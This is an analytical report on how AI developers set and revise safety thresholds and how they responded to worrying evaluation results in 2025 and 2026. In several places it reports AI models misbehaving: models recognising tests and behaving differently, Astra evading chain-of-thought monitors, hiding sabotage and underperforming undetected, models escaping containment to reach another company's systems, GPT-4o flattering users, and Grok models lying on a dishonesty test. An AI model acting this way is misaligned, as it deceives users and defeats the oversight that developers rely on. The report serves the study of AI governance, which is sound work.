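In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

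### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new biological weapons

Anthropic faced a similar problem in November with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which covers new weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19.

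That threshold depends on whether a model could replace rare specialists, which a biology quiz cannot establish. In one exercise, Anthropic had people use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare-earth elements. Graders then assessed their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card.

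Some of the results look worrying. The graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports produced with it. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

Other findings point the opposite way. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of ideas that were minor variations on existing work. A tool that speeds up reading and calculation but can't tell a good plan from a bad one is a poor substitute for a leading specialist.

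It is less clear what result would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's policy does not specify a score for this threshold, and Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered it. The company may have an internal pass mark, but a reader cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough or whether the time savings counted. The teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, not necessarily because of the model. Better software might have produced better reports, which weakens the case for ruling the ability out.

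Mowshowitz agreed with the decision. He thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. He also thought that Anthropic usually decides well, although he described its method as gathering data and then going by "vibes". He worried about a later model that overcomes these weaknesses, because he was not convinced that Anthropic would catch the change in advance with this method.

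Relying on experts also makes repeated testing slow. MCNAIR published an independent review of the same judgement about the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, and pointed out how much that judgement depended on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. A company that releases a model every couple of months will find it hard to run a large human study each time, and even harder to run a second one when the first is unclear.

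Mowshowitz did object to a different judgement in the same system card, that the model had not triggered Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold, which Anthropic had rewritten since Opus 4.6, includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. METR's estimate is consistent with research having doubled in speed, but does not show that it has. The two figures may measure different things, however, since Anthropic counts only a rise in the overall pace of progress.

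### Do published results support the conclusions?

Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. They used it to assess three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none.

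One missing item was a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a judgement. OpenAI's framework refers to "indicative thresholds" that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold, but the company kept them internal. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation, so readers could not judge how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

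Other critics of these reports concluded that the published results mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. OpenAI judged that o3 was close to the company's High threshold for biology but had not reached it. The model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of the threshold. Google DeepMind supported its reassuring conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests, also without stating what scores would have been cause for concern.

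High scores on such tests don't show that a model is dangerous, and the companies may have had better evidence that was unsafe to publish. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company's private judgement is sound or just convenient.

Reed and colleagues sent their assessment to each company's safety team and considered any objections before settling the ratings. They accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of binding itself to one number. But they think the company should publish, before testing, an example of the results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. The company could change its mind later if it learned something new.

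This would not be a decision rule, because it would not require any action. It would still have answered Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2, and a company that later set aside its own example would at least have to explain why. Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, from companies that were already among the most open, and their impression is that reporting has since become more detailed. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 fits that impression, since Anthropic lists the limits the model passed and admits that the survey had no limits.

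### Before and after safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting around them or stealing the weights, while testing the finished product estimates what a user can get from it in practice. Using one result to answer the other question can lead to a bad decision. For example, a model that knows the answers to 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses half of the questions at random will score only 40%, which understates its knowledge by half.

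Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that decision-makers need both results. They describe four possible combinations, each with different consequences:

| | The finished model reliably refuses | The finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Release is probably safe, even if the developer publishes the weights | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
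| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Release through a controlled service may be safe, but the developer must protect the weights | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Testers can underestimate the danger in both cases. They may fail to draw out everything the model can do, or fail to find a trick that gets past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat even the top-left result as strong evidence rather than proof.

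An early 2025 review of company practice found that developers rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models for dangerous knowledge but didn't report how well the finished models refused. OpenAI reported both kinds of result for o1. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested finished models, possibly because companies didn't give them anything else.

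For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions with the safety training removed as well as the final model. A decision rule should likewise separate the two kinds of result. The score without safeguards should determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and how well the company must protect its weights. The score with safeguards should determine whether the protections are good enough for release. Otherwise a company could cite the model's refusals as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, and then apply weaker security.

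### When a model recognises the test

Any of these results can mislead if a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Testers often check that text for signs that a model has recognised a test, so both changes make a reassuring result harder to trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

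A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on the result of a tendency test. For example, a model might take a forbidden action in 1% of real tasks, and its developer might release it only if it never takes that action in 1,000 test tasks. If the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, it has almost no chance of passing. But if it recognises 900 of the tasks as tests and avoids the action in all of them, it can fail only on the other 100, and its chance of passing rises to about 37%.

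A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately underperform on an ability test, a possibility that OpenAI's framework already covers. Recognition is less of a problem when the result is alarming, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the test. Bad behaviour also deserves attention, although a model may occasionally misbehave because it thinks an artificial scenario is fiction.

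A decision rule could state in advance that a reassuring score counts as inconclusive if the model shows signs of recognising more than a certain share of the tasks as tests. This measure would be crude, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic tried to address this with Opus 4.6 by repeating some behaviour tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Records of real use inside the company can also help, since the model has less reason to treat that work as a test.

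A model can also influence its own evaluation more directly. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that ran the model's own tests and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. The company did not think this posed a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A careful rule would require someone to check the code behind the deciding score without help from the model being evaluated.

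## Do the rules stay the same until a result arrives?

The rules often change before a result arrives. A developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, even while a new model is being tested, and most changes to existing promises so far have loosened them. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhu's *Silent Revision*, which compares successive versions of the frameworks and checks how much each developer told readers about the changes.

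### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu's collection has 52 entries, of which 43 are versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and nine are related documents. The 43 versions include files that a company replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also gathered whatever each developer had published to explain a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve of these pairs, counting any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Each of the resulting 710 entries either follows one commitment from the older version to the newer one or records a new commitment.

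A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment without changing its strength does not count. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's own account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Sometimes the answer is "partly". In February 2026, for example, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. It described this in its list of changes as "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader would learn that the timing had changed but not that the discussions could become less frequent. Zhu counts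 such a change as silent under the strict measure but not under the lenient one.

### What changed, and what developers announced

For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer published some account of the revision. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict measure (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one. These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

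In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Version 2 has only a clause that lets the company decide when to use third-party evaluation, and its list of twelve changes leaves this one out.

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 75% of them, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. That share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are counted as changes too. A framework can gain many commitments while its old ones become looser, as Anthropic's did with version 3.0. By Zhu's count, that revision weakened or removed 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26.

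On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to tell apart. Developers were therefore about equally likely to mention the subject of a change in both cases, but less likely to make clear that a promise had been weakened than that one had been strengthened.

The most important commitments for a decision rule are those that state what a result obliges the developer to do. Zhu found 60 material changes to these commitments, 57 of them in revisions that came with an account. Of those 57, 53% were silent on the strict measure, so someone who relied on the announcements would have missed about half of them. On the lenient measure, 28% were silent. Developers announced these changes better than changes to test methods (72% silent on the strict measure) or to internal governance (78%), perhaps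 because it is hard to announce a new framework without mentioning that it drops a promise to pause.

These numbers depend on fine judgements, and AI models checked the coding. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No second human coded the data, and Zhu both wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements. One of the frameworks belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

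The models' codes matched Zhu's well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. On announcements, the two sample coders' agreement with Zhu was about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the tendency towards weakening look fairly reliable, but the lenient rate could easily change again.

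Anyone who has both versions can compare them, so a silent change is not necessarily a concealed one, and Zhu makes no claim about motives. The easiest remedy is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu traced another revision, for which Anthropic had published a redline, and found all five material changes marked. Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision did not identify two of the five. The company has published redlines for five revisions of its policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to version 3.0.

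### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a definite response to a broad condition: the company's "commitment to follow" its safety levels meant pausing or delaying whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, dealt with the same situation differently. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, which was more than 4,700 words long.

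Version 2.2 still included a narrower promise to pause. If a model in training proved as capable as one already requiring ASL-3 security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The company also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances if it could not secure them.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced both promises with the narrower promises to delay that depend on competitors' positions. This time Anthropic announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments, explained why at length, and described the replacements as "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

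Anthropic replaced the general form of its promise to pause in 2024, although someone following only the announcements would have concluded that the promise ended in 2026. The announcement of version 3.0 also left out some smaller commitments that Anthropic had dropped. One was the promise to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have exact thresholds. The old policy had also called for a full assessment once a model was notably more capable on automated tests, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic announced the new schedule of Risk Reports but not the removal of this trigger.

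### Meta and Google DeepMind

When Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, it changed the response to a model with High risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta openly states this in its list of changes.

The practical difference is smaller than those headings suggest. Under the old text, staff also had to add safeguards that would reduce the risk to a moderate level, so release was already possible. The new text is stricter because it requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu recorded the change as mixed and, under the coding rules, counted it as a weakening. But the default has changed from "do not release" to "deploy." Staff used to have to justify an exception, and now they have to show that the conditions are met. A tired committee may treat those two tasks differently.

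Meta had made an earlier change with less notice. By late March 2025, it had replaced the file for version 1.1 with a different text but kept the version number, so two copies of version 1.1 could contain different commitments. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, while the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. The replacement also changed which result would lead Meta to refuse to release a model.

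Google DeepMind changed a threshold rather than a response. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached a critical level for AI research if it could substantially accelerate progress from "2020-2024 rates", or already had, with 2x given as an example. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped the 2x example and replaced "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

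Zhu's own rules treat examples as illustrations, so the loss of the "2x" example might not count as material. The loss of the baseline is harder to dismiss as immaterial. Suppose the rate of AI progress was 1.6 times the 2020 to 2024 average in 2025, and 2.4 times that average in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be more than twice as fast as the old baseline but only 1.5 times as fast as in 2025, and a company could reasonably call either baseline "historical".

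Another difference is that the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, and the new one covers a model that "has been used" to do so. Testers can look for an ability before release, but they can't observe what a model has done until people have used it.

In the same revision, Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Zhu counted 17 weakenings in that revision, and the company's announcement did not fully identify any of them. The next revision, version 3.1, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

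### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's limit of one in 20 on forbidden biology and chemistry questions was not the only number it published. Its framework of August 2025 also set a limit on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK, and xAI (2025) repeated that limit in December, calling it one of its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". The dishonesty rate had to be below one in two.

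MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first record the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. They then ask about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The first answer counts as a lie if the model's belief is consistent and the answer contradicts that belief.

While the limit was in effect, xAI reported rates in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

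| Model and setting | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
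| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit within a week of the framework's publication, and xAI released it anyway. In the model's card, xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention the limit. xAI said that the model was for programming and that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The framework had no exception for coding tools, and xAI gave this reason after it had the score, although its judgement about a coding tool may be fair.

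xAI had found that adding a few sentences about truthfulness to Grok 4 Fast's standing instructions cut the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. It left these sentences out of its own standing instructions and recommended that developers add them if truthfulness was particularly important to their product. Even with them, the version without reasoning would have exceeded the limit.

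Grok 4.1 barely stayed within the limit. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval around its measured rate of 49% runs from about 46% to 52%, so its true rate could have been on either side of the limit.

xAI (2026) then dropped the number from its framework of 30 June 2026, along with the limit of one in 20 for biology and chemistry questions. It now applies unspecified "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of safety, and makes its final decision by "overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the honesty result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The rate was 0.67%, but it can't be compared with the earlier figures because xAI had changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying.

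There was a good case for dropping this limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an online critique published shortly after the August 2025 framework, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. The limit was also strangely generous, since it let a model lie almost half the time. The new framework is stricter in one respect, because xAI's promise to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable now covers development as well as release. But if xAI had learned that MASK was a poor test, it could have set a limit on a better one. Instead, it removed a rule that outsiders could check and published no explanation.

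### Eight days in May 2025

The date of a change can matter as much as its wording. Zhu dates version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to 14 May 2025. That version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 protections, the first time it had to meet the standard.

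Anthropic published a redline of this revision, so the change was not silent in Zhu's sense. The timing also doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the standard because of Opus 4's test results. Employees who need access to the weights for their work are very hard to guard against, and the company may have concluded that it had promised more than it could deliver. But a developer that is about to release a model has usually done much of its testing and knows which of its safeguards are ready, so a change made then needs a better explanation than the same change made a year earlier.

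### Learning, or moving the threshold?

Readers should expect a framework to change over the years. Microsoft says it expects to revise its own significantly as AI abilities and methods of managing risk advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's 2025 revision gave more weight to automated tests because developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them. The article adds that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Relying more on automated tests may have been a sensible response to faster releases, and also convenient for a company that had reportedly shortened its reviews.

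Anthropic gave fuller reasons for version 3.0. It said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone, and that other companies and governments had not taken the action it had hoped for. It chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Changing a promise openly in advance is better than breaking it later or interpreting the evidence so that the promise never applies.

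The first reason has real support. Anthropic had resorted to a staff survey to apply the old research threshold to Opus 4.6, so the threshold needed rewriting. Anthropic then revised the research threshold in its separate compliance framework in June and again in July. It said the June change would better reflect the underlying danger and clarify how it would apply the threshold. Two revisions in seven weeks could mean the company was learning quickly, but they also gave outsiders little time to see how any one version worked.

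The second is a weaker reason to drop the pause. The original promise should have taken effect when the protections were found to be out of reach, so that finding can't also be the reason for removing the promise unless something else has changed.

In Anthropic's view, others had become less likely to act too. That can justify refusing to pause when others don't, but it doesn't explain why the company also stopped promising to list abilities that needed investigation. Keeping a list takes little effort, whatever competitors do. When a developer cites competition as its reason for loosening promises, readers can check whether it loosened only those that competition makes harder to keep.

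The proportion of revisions that weaken a framework can't by itself show whether companies are honestly correcting early promises that went too far or avoiding inconvenient rules, since both would mostly loosen the frameworks. Changes to public text may also differ from changes in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows that a company might simplify its published promises while making its internal procedures stricter, but adds that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening without a record of the reasons. This uncertainty matters most when a major release is near.

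The timing of a change isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart either. A developer learns most about a threshold when a model approaches it, because testers discover only then which words are vague and which tests have become too easy. The developer also has the strongest motive to move the threshold then. In a clinical trial, an independent committee can keep interim results from the people who might change the plan, but at an AI company the executives who approve the framework usually also see the scores.

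A developer could instead settle which version of its rule applies to a model before the model's main tests begin. Later revisions would apply only to the next model, unless they made the rule stricter. If the rule had a mistake too serious to leave until the next model, the developer could judge the current model under both versions and publish both conclusions. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic would report whether the model had crossed the newer threshold and whether it could do the job of an entry-level researcher, which is what Anthropic had asked about Opus 4.6.

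## What did developers do when their own tests gave worrying results?

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to worrying results roughly as they had promised at least once, though OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what one of its promises meant. In other cases, a developer acted, or carried on as planned, when no published rule covered the decision. Most of the cases involve OpenAI, partly because it published several long statements in 2026 about work it had stopped.

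### Claude Opus 4

Under Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, the company had to treat a new model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model fell short. For the biological weapons threshold, that meant applying ASL-3 protections.

In one test of Claude Opus 4, small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet earned an average of 25% of the marks. Those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards earned 63%, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 earned 42%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which under its policy had the same consequence as concluding that it had.

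Anthropic released both models on 22 May 2025, Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 standard. It called the stronger protections precautionary and provisional. In February, when it reported its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already seen a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3. It therefore had about three months' warning and could switch the protections on at launch.

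The policy required this action, although Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. The two releases are also unusually good evidence that a test result mattered, because the same company launched both models on the same day, presumably under the same commercial pressure, and gave stronger protections to the one with the more worrying score. Anthropic probably expected Opus 4 to be the more dangerous model before testing, so the scores may have confirmed its plan more than they changed it. Still, Anthropic had made a plan and had the protections ready.

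### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework requires it to have safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

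In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of Astra showed large gains in programming and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical ability, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

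Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

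The final determination came on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In assessments led by human experts, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

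This evidence tests the threshold capability much more directly than a biology quiz tests the ability to make a biological weapon. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether it succeeds, which helps explain why OpenAI needed less than four weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the published examples cover only a few.

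OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Several safeguards were in place by then:

- The model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters stood behind those refusals.
- Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later.
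- Monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop a task that looked unauthorised.
- Inside the company, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff encrypted the saved versions of the model. New versions had to pass alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff could have them as coding agents.

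OpenAI judged that these measures sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so the 91.5% shows an improvement, but readers can't tell how close the decision was.

OpenAI acted before it had found that Astra was Critical, which was more cautious than its promise to halt required. But the pause was only partial, and OpenAI never announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards fell short, so the promise never clearly applied.

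### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped several other kinds of work in 2026, but some of these pauses were not responses to evaluation results. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, some of its models got past the controls meant to contain them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Although this happened during a test, OpenAI was responding to what the models had done to another company, which no test score would have shown.

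On 18 August, OpenAI presented the July incident and the early evidence about Astra together as its reasons for slowing down. In a statement two weeks later, it explained more clearly what each had caused.

| Start | Cause | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Incident | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case by case, as it secured each kind of work |
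| After the July incident | Incident | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, including Astra | After two weeks |
| After the July incident | Incident | Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | The largest restarted on 28 August |
| 7 August | Evaluation | Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Case by case; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
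| 20 September | Incident | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1 October |

OpenAI paused some activities involving one model after the evaluation, but it paused whole types of work across several models after the incidents. One likely reason is that a breach is hard to explain away, whereas people can always dispute a test score by arguing about the tasks. The incidents also exposed faults in research systems that many models shared, so a broader pause made sense.

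The September pause also tested a new rule, which OpenAI had described in August. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an immediate halt, but in OpenAI's version people still have to stop the work themselves. Even so, the decision rule is nearly complete, with an observable trigger, an action, a deadline and a default for unclear cases.

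On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the timings from OpenAI's account. The monitors detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If this alert had the highest priority, staff took roughly five times as long as the August rule allowed.

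OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That makes the order faster to carry out, but it doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to give it, which may have been most of the delay in September.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on 5 February 2026. The framework called for safeguards against misuse once a model reached the High level in cybersecurity. It also called for safeguards against the model itself taking unauthorised actions, and the dispute was about when those applied.

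OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached the High level, but it could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High. This was the first model the company had rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it with safeguards against misuse but without the second set of safeguards. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

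OpenAI denied this. It said the second set of safeguards was necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Critics answered that a company that finds its own rule unclear should fix the wording before a release rather than explain it afterwards.

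OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that can write attack software but soon loses track of a long task is less likely to do serious damage on its own. OpenAI has since applied the same reading in the Astra system card, where it explains that its framework requires safeguards for internal use because of both Astra's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously".

But a rule with two conditions needs a good test for each. OpenAI was cautious about the first condition and treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. On the second, it accepted indirect evidence as enough to rule the ability out, so the release went ahead without the extra safeguards. An outsider could not have predicted this from the framework, and only OpenAI, which wanted to launch the model, could settle the ambiguity beforehand.

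### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had no rule for the problem its testers noticed. Its launch process included automated tests, safety checks, trials with a small share of users, and sessions where experienced staff tried the model and gave their impressions. None of the automated tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

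The numbers looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures from many people than to a vague warning from a few, and it finished releasing the update on 25 April. Users soon found that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

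The company later said the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad "personality" as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try models earlier.

A numerical threshold would not have helped, because OpenAI had no score to compare with it, and the testers had not named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI needed a rule for when testers' impressions and the statistics disagree. For example, if two or more expert testers report strange behaviour, the launch could be delayed for a week while somebody investigates. OpenAI's new promise goes some way towards this by allowing testers' impressions to outweigh statistics. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps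 that promise, since they do not normally learn what the testers said.

### Releases that went ahead

Other worrying results had little or no effect on a release. In the clearest case of a developer going ahead despite its own rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty.

In spring 2025, the cybersecurity results of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early warning alert threshold. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might do so within months. It reported that it was speeding up its work on safeguards and putting a response plan in place, and it kept the model available. This followed its framework, under which an alert requires a plan but does not hold up a release.

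OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports worrying results. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and the monitors sometimes missed its sabotage.

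This affected one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, since its monitors read that text both inside the company and in the released product. OpenAI released the model anyway. It pointed out that the worst findings came from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. In another set of tests, designed after the July incident, models faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

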